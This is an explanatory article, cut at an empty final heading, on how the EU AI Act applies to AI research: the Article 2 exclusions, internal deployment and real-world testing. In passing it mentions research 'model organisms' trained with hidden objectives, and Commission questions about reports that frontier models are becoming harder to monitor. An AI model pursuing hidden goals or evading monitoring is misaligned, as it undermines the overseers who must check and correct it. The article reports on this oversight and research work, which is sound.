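# The misconception that the EU AI Act regulates AI research

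## What the Act regulates and why people think it covers research

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, excludes AI built and used only for scientific research, as well as research and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into use. The Act still affects research at two points, when researchers run trials on people outside the laboratory and when they publish. Critics often describe the Act as a burden on scientific work and say that a university group has to think about compliance before it trains a model, or even before it studies one, but this is false as a general statement.

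A university team might train a model to rank job applicants. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so this project comes closer than most academic work to falling under the Act's strictest requirements.

### A law about supply and use

The Act is mostly a product law, like the EU's rules on machinery and medical devices. Such rules bind the people who supply or use a product, and they apply from when it is supplied or first used. The scope list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, a public copy of the amended text, includes providers, deployers, importers, distributors and manufacturers who sell AI inside their own products, but not researchers or developers as such.

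A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. Developing a system or model does not by itself make someone a provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

Placing on the market means making a system or general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, in the EU for its intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Only systems can be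 put into service, so a general-purpose model comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market.

While the team uses the applicant-ranking model only to sort old CVs for a paper, nobody has supplied it to anyone or used it for hiring. If the university's personnel office starts using it to shortlist real candidates, the university has put a high-risk system into service for its own use and is both provider and deployer. If the team gives it to a recruitment firm for the same purpose, the firm becomes the deployer. Moving the laboratory out of Europe would not change much, because the Act also covers providers and deployers in other countries when people in the EU use the system's output.

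The word "commercial" causes trouble. *Position* (Wernick and Meding, 2026), a paper by two researchers at the University of Tübingen, takes its meaning from the Blue Guide, the European Commission's manual on EU product rules. The guide defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Whether a context is business-related depends, case by case, on the regularity of the supplies, the character of the product and its producer, and the supplier's intentions. A non-profit body can therefore act commercially, though a charity or hobbyist who occasionally gives something away does not.

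Wernick and Meding would read "commercial" even more broadly, to cover professional activity in general, including at universities. They argue that public authorities can be providers under the Act and that many high-risk uses are in the public sector, so a narrow reading would exempt the public sector and defeat the law's purpose. This argument is weaker than it seems because the definition of putting into service has no commercial element. A public body puts a system into service when it builds the system and then uses it or supplies it directly to a user. Much public-sector AI would therefore stay within the Act even if "commercial" were read narrowly. Their better argument is that the Act has an exception for personal, non-professional activity for deployers but not for providers. There is no case law on the question yet.

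### The tiers and their dates

The obligations of providers and deployers depend on the tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the tiers for AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, has a timeline with the dates after the amendment.

| Tier | What falls in it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 for eight of them; 2 December 2026 for the ninth, AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
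| High-risk systems | Listed sensitive uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring (Annex III); AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Transparency duties | Certain systems, such as those that interact with people or generate content | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December 2026 for some content generators already on the market |
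| General-purpose models | Models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as large language models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Most AI systems fall into none of these tiers, and the Act leaves them unregulated. The applicant-ranking model, however, falls into the high-risk tier. The Commission's example of a high-risk employment tool is CV-sorting software for recruitment.

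The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, govern the training data, keep technical documentation, and maintain accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Wernick and Meding put the maximum fine at €15 million for breaching these duties and €35 million for a prohibited practice. They point out that ordinary researchers lack the time, budget and expertise for such compliance work, which explains why academics care so much about where the Act's scope ends.

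However, the high-risk rules do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to apply in 2026, but the amendment (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. Even a company that sold the applicant-ranking system today would not have to follow the high-risk rules until December 2027.

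### Where the claim comes from

The claim had some basis in 2021, because the Commission's proposal of 21 April excluded systems for exclusively military purposes but had no exclusion for research. Its definition of putting into service already covered a developer's own use, so a laboratory that ran its own system could reasonably wonder whether it was a provider. In *Proposed EU AI Act*, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) called the proposal ambiguous on whether it covered research and development, and expected confusion and extra burden for universities and smaller firms. Wernick and Meding name Smuha and colleagues (2021) and Bogucki and colleagues (2022) among the scholars who criticised early drafts for lacking a research exclusion, and add that the Commission's impact assessment did not review the effect on academic research.

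The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, was the first to propose an exclusion for research. Its Slovenian presidency announced the exclusion in a progress report of 22 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The Act would not cover systems and outputs "used for the sole purpose of research and development". The accompanying compromise text was narrower, excluding only systems developed specifically for scientific research and used only for that purpose. Kazim and colleagues had asked for an exclusion and welcomed this one, but they immediately saw that a developer might exploit it by presenting work aimed at a particular product as research.

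The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating table from November 2023, sets the later versions of the Act side by side. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 contained two research exclusions. The first, which survives as Article 2(6), excluded systems for the sole purpose of scientific research. The second excluded "any research and development activity regarding AI systems", without conditions. Read literally, the second exclusion would have covered a company's trials on the public.

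Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its amendments, published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), mentioned systems for purely scientific purposes only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory paragraph that precedes a law's articles. In the articles, Parliament exempted research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The amendments would also have let the Commission adopt further rules to prevent abuse of this exemption. A separate amendment exempted open-source AI components, with several exceptions.

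The negotiators combined the two positions. They kept the Council's paragraph on scientific research and extended it to cover models as well as systems. The table lists the paragraph on research activity in general, now Article 2(8), as the Council's, but its limits come from Parliament. The exclusion ends once a system or model is placed on the market, and it doesn't cover real-world testing. The negotiators dropped Parliament's anti-abuse power. The open-source exemption was still in square brackets two weeks before the political talks of 6 December 2023, but it reached the final Act as Article 2(12). The 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 2 but not the two research exclusions.

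The best-known protest appeared seventeen months after a research exclusion came before the Council. On 28 April 2023 LAION, a German association for open AI research, announced its letter in *A CALL TO PROTECT OPEN-SOURCE AI IN EUROPE* (2023). Supporters included ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories, and prominent machine-learning researchers such as Sepp Hochreiter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Bernhard Schölkopf. The complaint in LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* is about foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that the final Act covers as general-purpose models. The signatories feared that rules putting every such model in the high-risk class would make it difficult or impossible for open-source developers in Europe to work on them. Such rules, they wrote, could limit academic freedom and keep European researchers from studying important models.

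LAION was predicting what Parliament's text would require, seven weeks before Parliament voted. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), a commentary published days after the letter, noted that neither the Commission's nor the Council's version had treated open-source AI as a separate category. The worry had some basis, since the open-source exemption that Parliament adopted in June expressly excluded foundation models.

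In a letter of 26 July 2023, GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and other organisations asked for more support for open-source development in the final text. According to Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023), they wanted clearer definitions of AI components and raised the position of hobbyists and researchers. On 21 September, LAION published another letter, *TOWARDS A TRANSPARENT AI FUTURE* (2023), with Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University among the supporters. It asked Parliament to regulate the applications of AI and not the underlying technology, partly because other groups need access to a model to check a scientific result.

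All three letters concerned drafts. Wernick and Meding discuss the law as enacted, and they still argue that its obligations apply to AI research in many more cases than researchers or legislators realised. They worry about what happens when researchers upload code and models alongside a paper, which major machine-learning conferences encourage. They accept that Article 2(6) protects in-house scientific work, but they think this protection is very narrow.

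### Three claims in one sentence

The AI Act does not require scientists to obtain a licence before examining a model or writing about it. "The AI Act regulates research" can mean that studying AI requires permission, but none of the statements above goes that far. The closest is LAION's fear that researchers would be unable to study important models, which was a prediction about the side effects of a draft.

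The claim that the Act regulates research can also mean that building AI in a laboratory triggers duties. The 2021 proposal allowed this reading, but the Council and Parliament ruled it out. The applicant-ranking team can train and test its model in the laboratory, on as many old CVs as data protection law allows, without becoming a provider. The pre-market exclusion does not cover real-world testing, so it would not apply if the team tested the system on people actually applying for jobs.

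The claim that the Act regulates research can also mean that releasing the results triggers duties, and on this reading the critics have a case. If the team posts its model online with a demo page, it may have supplied a high-risk system to the public, depending on what "commercial" means and whether it posted a model or a complete system. Wernick and Meding quote the Commission's reassurance that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before the AI "is marketed or put into operation". That doesn't resolve the team's situation, because posting the model may itself put it on the market.

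## What the two research exclusions cover

Two paragraphs of Article 2 keep the applicant-ranking model outside the Act while it stays in the laboratory. Article 2(6), the scientific-research exclusion, covers a system or model as long as its only purpose is science. Article 2(8), the pre-market exclusion, covers research, testing and development until someone places the result on the market or puts it into service. A start-up building a product for sale can rely on this exclusion as much as a university can.

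### Systems made only for science

Article 2(6) has two conditions. The developers must have made the system or model "specifically" for scientific research and development, and whoever puts it into service must do so for that purpose alone. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) give medical examples in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research meets both conditions. A hospital research unit that builds a lung-cancer system and uses it in routine care does not. Nor does a university that buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research, because the company made it for diagnosis.

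The phrase "specifically developed" in Article 2(6) is hard to apply when a system's purpose changes during development. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a team that starts building a melanoma detector for patients, then decides halfway through to finish it purely as a research tool. Read literally, Article 2(6) might not cover the tool, since part of its development had a clinical aim. They call the case unclear but say that refusing the exclusion would not be logical. Judging the system by its final purpose would make more sense, since an abandoned plan puts no patient at risk, but the wording leaves open whether that is the right test.

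Many research tools now contain another company's language model, made for general use. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, notes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models". The "or" suggests that a system built for science could qualify for the exclusion even if the model inside it does not. Pistillo leaves this open, and another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. If the suggestion is right, a purpose-built interview simulator running on a commercial model would be outside the Act, but the model's supplier would still have its own duties.

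The Act needs Article 2(6) as well as Article 2(8) because AI built for research can also be put into service. Suppose the university's economists use the applicant-ranking model every year to score an archive of old CVs for a long study of the labour market. The model is finished and in regular use, so the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) may no longer apply. Article 2(6) still covers the model if the team built it for research. The drafting is untidy because the Act defines putting into service only for systems, while both research exclusions apply the phrase to models too. Article 2(6) also leaves out placing on the market, which matters when researchers publish.

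The exclusion covers only systems whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, so a system with a second, non-scientific purpose does not qualify, and neither does one that is merely used in research. Under Recital 25, "any other AI system that may be used" for research and development remains subject to the Act. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that turns out to be commercially valuable loses its exclusion retroactively. Nothing in Article 2(6) or Recital 25 suggests that it does. The Act would apply to the new use, but the earlier research would not become a breach.

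### Work before release or use

Article 2(8) covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is on the market or in service. Recital 25 confirms that this includes product-oriented research. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) describes the paragraph as covering AI developed solely for research and development, but the word "solely" does not appear in it. The paper also criticises both exclusions for depending on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research, although neither depends on who pays for the work.

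The Act therefore does not apply to the applicant-ranking team's laboratory work. The team can train the model, compare it with human recruiters' past decisions and measure whether it disadvantages women, without having to decide whether the project is pure science or an early product. If the team hopes to found a company, Article 2(6) may not apply, but Article 2(8) still covers the work. Using real CVs does not change this, because studying old applications is not using the model to hire. Data protection law still applies, and under Recital 25 researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

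The legal scholar Michèle Finck objected in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) that Article 2(8) seems to exclude only what the Act would not cover anyway. Before release or use, there is no provider for the Act to bind. Pistillo largely agrees about the effect and reads Article 2(8) as consistent with the Act's general scope rather than an exception to it.

Still, Article 2(8) is useful because the Act also binds deployers, the users of a system, without defining "use". A developer who runs a prototype is using it in the ordinary sense. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) interpret "use" as use after a system has reached the market or gone into service, but they are not binding. Article 2(8) gives developers the same assurance in the law itself. It also specifies that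 the exclusion does not cover real-world testing.

The development phase still matters for a later product, despite the exclusion. Under Recital 25, a system that results from research must comply with the Act if someone releases or uses it. Several high-risk requirements, such as those on training data and technical documentation, concern choices that developers make early on. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether a provider would have to check a trained model back to its origin, which they think would be practically impossible. That is too pessimistic for a team that trained its own model and kept records. But a team with commercial plans has a reason to start recording where its CVs came from long before the Act applies to it, and this is a modest burden on research.

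### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research; Recital 25 only contrasts it with product-oriented research. The distinction hardly matters while a system is still in development, because Article 2(8) covers both kinds of research. It becomes important once the system is in service, because then only Article 2(6) can keep the system outside the Act.

Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which also treats the two kinds of research differently. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research is "any scientific development related to product development" or the further development of a substance, and can include scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo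 draws two tests from these definitions, based on the scale of the work and its purpose.

Applied to AI, the tests would favour small, contained experiments that do not aim to improve a product. One of Pistillo's examples is a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it. Another is a model trained for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. By contrast, finding ways to use graphics processors more efficiently or to patch weaknesses in a current system would be product-oriented.

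The purpose test fits the Act better than the scale test. Article 2(6) refers to purpose but not size, and a limit in tonnes has no obvious equivalent in AI. Pistillo concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the analysis, also accepts that the Commission might include research on that scale. The purpose test is still hard to apply, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product.

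Recital 159 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is much broader. It counts technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research as scientific, so a company's work on a new product could often qualify. But that definition is hard to apply in full to the AI Act, because the Act's Recital 25 separates product-oriented work from science. The Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing, is a closer match. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* explains that one of that law's recitals includes research by any kind of institution but excludes research by businesses that aims to develop or improve products or services. Under that approach, some of the work in a company's laboratory could count as science, but not all of its development work would.

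The EU may soon have a general definition of scientific research. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one for the GDPR, in a separate Digital Omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act. Research would have to add to existing knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim to contribute to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. It could also serve a commercial interest. According to Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal largely kept this text in their joint draft of June 2026, but then proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla's version follows the OECD's approach to research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

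Other amendments would state that developing, training and testing AI can be scientific research, while others would state that it cannot. Some would delete the definition. At the end of September 2026 the committees still had to work through them. Even if Parliament and the Council agree on a text, it will define research for the GDPR, not the AI Act, though courts and regulators might well draw on it when interpreting the AI Act.

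The missing definition also raises the worry that firms will pass off product work as science. Liane Colonna of Stockholm University raised this worry about the proposed Act in a paper, asking in its title whether the exemption is a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", the use of gaps in a law to avoid its stricter rules. According to the summary in Aalborg University's seminar announcement, *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), the proposal overlooked how modern research mixes public and private bodies. Meszaros and colleagues have the same concern about the final Act. They note that some funders require universities to find a company partner, and that honest researchers may not know whether their work will have applications.

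The opportunity for abuse is narrower than this suggests. Before release or use, a company gains nothing by calling product development science, because Article 2(8) excludes the work either way. Once customers use the system for ordinary business, science is plainly not its sole purpose. The label could help between those stages, when a company uses a system internally or shares it with partners and says that everyone involved is doing research. A regulator would then have to prove what the system was for, which is hard.

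The European Commission appears not to have published draft or final guidelines on the two exclusions by early December 2026, a year after it promised them. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* called guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) a priority, especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates that statement to 4 December 2025. For now, the closest thing to an official interpretation is about a page in the guidelines on prohibited practices.

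### The personnel office, the chatbot and the banned practice

Neither exclusion applies if the university's personnel office starts shortlisting candidates with the applicant-ranking model. Article 2(6) does not apply because hiring is not scientific research, and Article 2(8) no longer applies because the university has put the model into service. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices give a similar example of a public authority that builds its own system to predict benefit fraud. Under the guidelines, the deployer is normally the organisation, not the individual employee. The university would therefore have the duties, and the postdoc who trained the model would not become personally liable as a deployer.

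A researcher who uses a bought chatbot to summarise papers or write code is also outside both exclusions. The supplier did not develop the chatbot specifically for science, and it is already on the market. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* similarly warns staff that Article 2(6) does not cover tools already on the market.

Most of the duties for a chatbot fall on its supplier, and most uses of AI are outside the Act's regulated tiers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that EFPIA, the drug industry's trade body, believes the high-risk rules would not govern most uses of AI in medicines research even if neither exclusion applied. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) contains separate, non-binding recommendations for researchers.

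The researcher's position changes if the laboratory uses the chatbot for something on the high-risk list, such as ranking applicants for a research post, which is hiring even though the employer is a laboratory. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices note that, under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The laboratory could then have the heavier duties of a provider as well as those of a deployer.

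Both exclusions allow research on prohibited practices. The bans cover placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. According to the Commission's guidelines, developers may experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product, because Article 2(8) covers early research and development. The guidelines also allow research under Article 2(6) into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from AI, despite the ban on harmful manipulation.

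The applicant-ranking team could therefore build a tool that infers emotions from recorded interviews and publish a study of how often it is wrong. The team would still need a lawful basis for processing the recordings and have to meet the ethical standards of its field. An employer that used the tool to read its workers' emotions would break the ban, unless it did so for medical or safety reasons.

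### A company's unreleased models

The hardest case is a company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own AI development. Companies often use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

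Suppose such a model writes code and runs experiments for its successor. The company can rely on Article 2(8) for its work on the successor, which is still in development. But on Pistillo's reading, that paragraph does not cover the company's use of the existing model, because the company has already put it to work. Article 2(6) is unlikely to help either, because the company's aim is a better product.

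Pistillo's case for applying the Act starts from the definition of putting into service, which includes supply for one's own use. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. A general-purpose model cannot itself be put into service, but under Recital 97 it counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. In practice, a model that does research will usually be part of a system, because it needs code, computing power and other tools. The case also depends on a link to the EU, such as staff in a European office who use the system or its results.

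Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that "placing on the market" includes making a model available within the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models lend this some support by listing use in internal processes as an example. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

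On the other side, the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only when providers place them on the market, and its definition of such models leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo puts this passage in a footnote, but it may be the companies' best argument, since they could say that customers receive the successor and never use the model that helped to build it. That argument weakens as the internal model does more of the successor's development, because its work becomes harder to call inessential.

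Pistillo concludes that the question remains open, but finds the route through Recital 97 more persuasive than the broad reading of "placing on the market". The text favours coverage where a company has built the model into a working system and relies on it to make products. If so, the practical consequences would come mainly from the rules on general-purpose models. For example, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for such models would have to test their internal models for the ability to automate AI research.

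Recent enforcement has not settled the matter. Euronews reported on the Act's first enforcement test in October 2026 (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and in November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

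The questions show that the Commission is willing to ask companies about what goes wrong in their laboratories and that it considers their safety practices part of its responsibility. They do not show that the Act covers every unreleased model. Both companies already have general-purpose models on the market, and the Code of Practice extends risk assessment for the most capable models to their development before release. The Commission can therefore ask how a company developed a model it later sold, and doing so does not commit it to a position on whether the Act covers a model the company keeps for itself. A request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

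## Testing AI on people outside the laboratory

Article 2(8) ends with the sentence "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." If the applicant-ranking team tried its model on people applying for jobs at a partner firm, the exclusion would not cover that test.

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated wording of Article 3(57), which defines testing in real-world conditions. This is a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, on tests outside them. A team can therefore run a trial without first doing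 all the compliance work required of a high-risk provider. If the team ignores the conditions, it loses this exemption, and the trial itself may count as putting the system into service.

### Where the laboratory ends

The Act does not define "real-world conditions". Meszaros and colleagues show why this matters with the example of an AI system running in a hospital room. It sends conversations between doctors and patients to a laboratory, where the developers test its predictions, and no doctor sees any output. Meszaros and colleagues think that whether this counts as a real-world test depends on the system's intended purpose. It may count if the system is meant to support diagnosis, even though doctors never see the output. If the developers are only checking the hardware, the data connection or how well the system handles noise, the work may still be ordinary development.

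This reading fits the definition, which does not depend on whether anyone acts on the output. But some of the safeguards, such as the requirement that predictions be reversible, make little sense for a silent system because no doctor sees its predictions.

The applicant-ranking team could design its study in several ways:

| Design | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Replay old, anonymised applications in the laboratory | Excluded by Article 2(8) |
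| Ask recruiters to use the model on invented applications | Probably excluded, as a simulated environment |
| Rank real applicants but hide the results from the firm | Probably a real-world test |
| Show the firm's recruiters the rankings of real applicants | A real-world test |

Testing an AI system on old applications is the easiest design legally, but it makes for a weaker study. Old records show how the people who got the job performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. They also can't show whether recruiters defer to the system's ranking.

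Meszaros and colleagues also list ways a developer might try to disguise a real-world test. One is to feed live data into a supposed simulation. Another is to split a diagnostic platform, get approval to test the part that prepares images, and officially keep the diagnostic models in the laboratory. A third is for a Belgian company to have an Indian company test its model on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues doubt that these would work, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU. Their argument is convincing for the first two but less so for the third, since the patients are in India and nobody in Europe has to use the output.

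### Getting approval and running the test

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Article 60, under which a provider or "prospective provider" may test a high-risk system, alone or with deployers, at any time before its release or use. In the example, the university would be the prospective provider and the partner firm would be the prospective deployer.

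The team first writes a testing plan, which describes the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration, monitoring and organisation. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the test will take place. The authority has to approve both the test and the plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the team can treat both as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, where the team has to wait for an authorisation.

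Article 60 also requires the Commission to specify what a plan must contain, but the Commission appears not to have adopted these rules by early December 2026. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists sandboxes as a priority and energy reporting as set aside, but doesn't mention testing plans. Until the rules exist, applicants have only the Act's one-sentence definition of a plan to work from, and authorities in different countries may ask for different things.

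The team must also register the test in an EU database. According to *Annex IX*, the entry includes contact details for the university and the firm, a short description of the system and a summary of the plan. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* notes that these entries go into a non-public part of the database. A university outside the EU would need a legal representative inside it, and any transfer of test data outside the EU needs safeguards.

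A test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The team can extend it by up to six more months without a second approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. A study of whether highly ranked applicants become good employees would take longer than a year, but following their careers after the firm has stopped using the model is arguably no longer a test of the system.

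The university has to provide the firm with instructions for using the system and sign an agreement with it on who is responsible for what. Both need suitably qualified people to oversee the test. They must also give "appropriate" protection to applicants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but Article 60 does not define that term.

The hardest condition for a hiring study to meet is that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's output. Once the firm has filled the post, it can't easily undo a bad ranking for an applicant who missed out. A study might meet the condition by having recruiters read every application themselves and send no rejections until they have checked the model's ranking.

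The team must report serious incidents to the authority. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so if the team found that its ranking unlawfully disadvantaged women, it might have to report it. The team would then have to reduce the harm immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without warning, and the university is liable under ordinary liability law for damage the test causes. When the test ends, the team reports the outcome to the authority.

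### Informed consent

Every applicant in the test must first give informed consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what they must be told: the aims and conditions of the test, any inconvenience, how long they will take part, how to ask for a prediction to be reversed or disregarded, the test's registration number, and a contact. They may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The team must date and document the consent and give each applicant a copy. Anyone who withdraws can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but the withdrawal does not affect work already done.

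This is difficult in recruitment, because someone who wants the job may doubt that refusing is harmless. The firm would need an equally good ordinary selection route for those who refuse. The applicants who agree may also differ from those who don't, which would bias the results. The consent rule also rules out any design that depends on applicants not knowing about the model.

Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the participants, and the testers must delete the participants' personal data afterwards.

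### The sandbox route

A provider can instead join a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. It agrees on a plan with the authority, which then supervises the work and gives guidance. The sandbox can include real-world testing, and the amended Act makes the testing plan part of the sandbox plan.

A participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the Act, though it is still liable for damage. The authority also writes an exit report, which the provider can later use as evidence of compliance. This would help a start-up more than a university team that wants to run one study and publish it.

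Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes, but only for certain public interests, such as health, the environment and public services. Recruitment for a private firm is not one of them. WilmerHale calls the provision very restrictive and says it imposes ten conditions.

Many researchers may not have a sandbox to join yet, because the amendment gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have one running, a year later than the original deadline. The European Commission took comments on its draft common rules until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. Under the Act, those rules must ensure that authorities decide on sandbox applications within three months, compared with 30 days for a testing plan under Article 60.

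### What the 2026 amendment changed

Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended it to high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. A hospital can now use Article 60 to test a high-risk diagnostic system on patients, though medical device law still applies.

Section B of Annex I covers products such as cars and aircraft, and the amendment moved machinery there from Section A. For these products, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests outside sandboxes. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limit, but not the condition that outputs be reversible. That omission is sensible because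 some outputs, such as braking a car, cannot be undone. A robotics group that wants to test a high-risk safety system for machinery in a working factory will therefore have to check its own country's rules.

The testing rules in Article 60 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements but not these rules. As a result, a university needs an approved plan before it can test an applicant-ranking system on consenting applicants, even though a company can, for now, sell such a system without meeting the main high-risk requirements.

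It is safer to assume that Article 60 already applies, although a team could argue that it has no practical effect yet because Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 60 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and legislators could easily have postponed it too. For now, a team that breaks its conditions faces fewer consequences, because the high-risk duties would not yet apply even if the trial counted as putting the system into service.

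### Systems built only for science

It is unclear whether a system built purely for science stays outside the Act when researchers test it on people. Under Article 2(8), real-world testing is not covered by "that exclusion", which most naturally means the exclusion in the same paragraph. Article 2(6), the scientific-research exclusion, has no sentence on real-world testing. Recital 25 also mentions such testing only when it discusses product-oriented research.

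The definition of a real-world test also suggests that the Act's testing rules don't apply to pure research. It covers tests of a system for its intended purpose that aim, among other things, to check compliance with the Act. Psychologists who build a system only to study how people react to automated rankings have no product to check. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices accept that research into people's responses to subliminal stimuli can fall under Article 2(6), and they assume that such research can involve human subjects.

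The objection to this reading is that researchers could avoid Article 60 by describing a trial as science. The "sole purpose" condition limits that risk, since Article 2(6) would not apply if the partner firm used the rankings to choose staff. If the team pays volunteers to apply for an invented job, the only purpose is research and the exclusion should apply. The hidden-ranking design is harder to classify because real applicants take part but the firm never uses the results. It probably qualifies for the exclusion if the team built the model only for research, but not if the team is also testing a future product.

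### Systems that are not high-risk

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover any real-world test, but Articles 60 and 60a provide a procedure only for high-risk systems. Suppose the team tests a chatbot that is not high-risk because it answers applicants' questions about the firm without assessing them. Article 60 does not require approval for this test, but only the sandbox route assures the team that the test does not count as putting the chatbot into service.

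Even if a test counted as putting the system into service, the Act would impose few duties on most such systems. For a chatbot, the main duty would be to tell people that they are dealing with AI. That could ruin an experiment on whether applicants can tell a chatbot from a human recruiter, unless the researchers built the chatbot only for scientific research and can rely on Article 2(6). The bans on prohibited practices apply to any test that counts as use or putting into service, and Article 60 does not lift them for high-risk systems. For example, the team could not rely on Article 60 to test its emotion-inference tool on a firm's workers.

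### Duties from other laws

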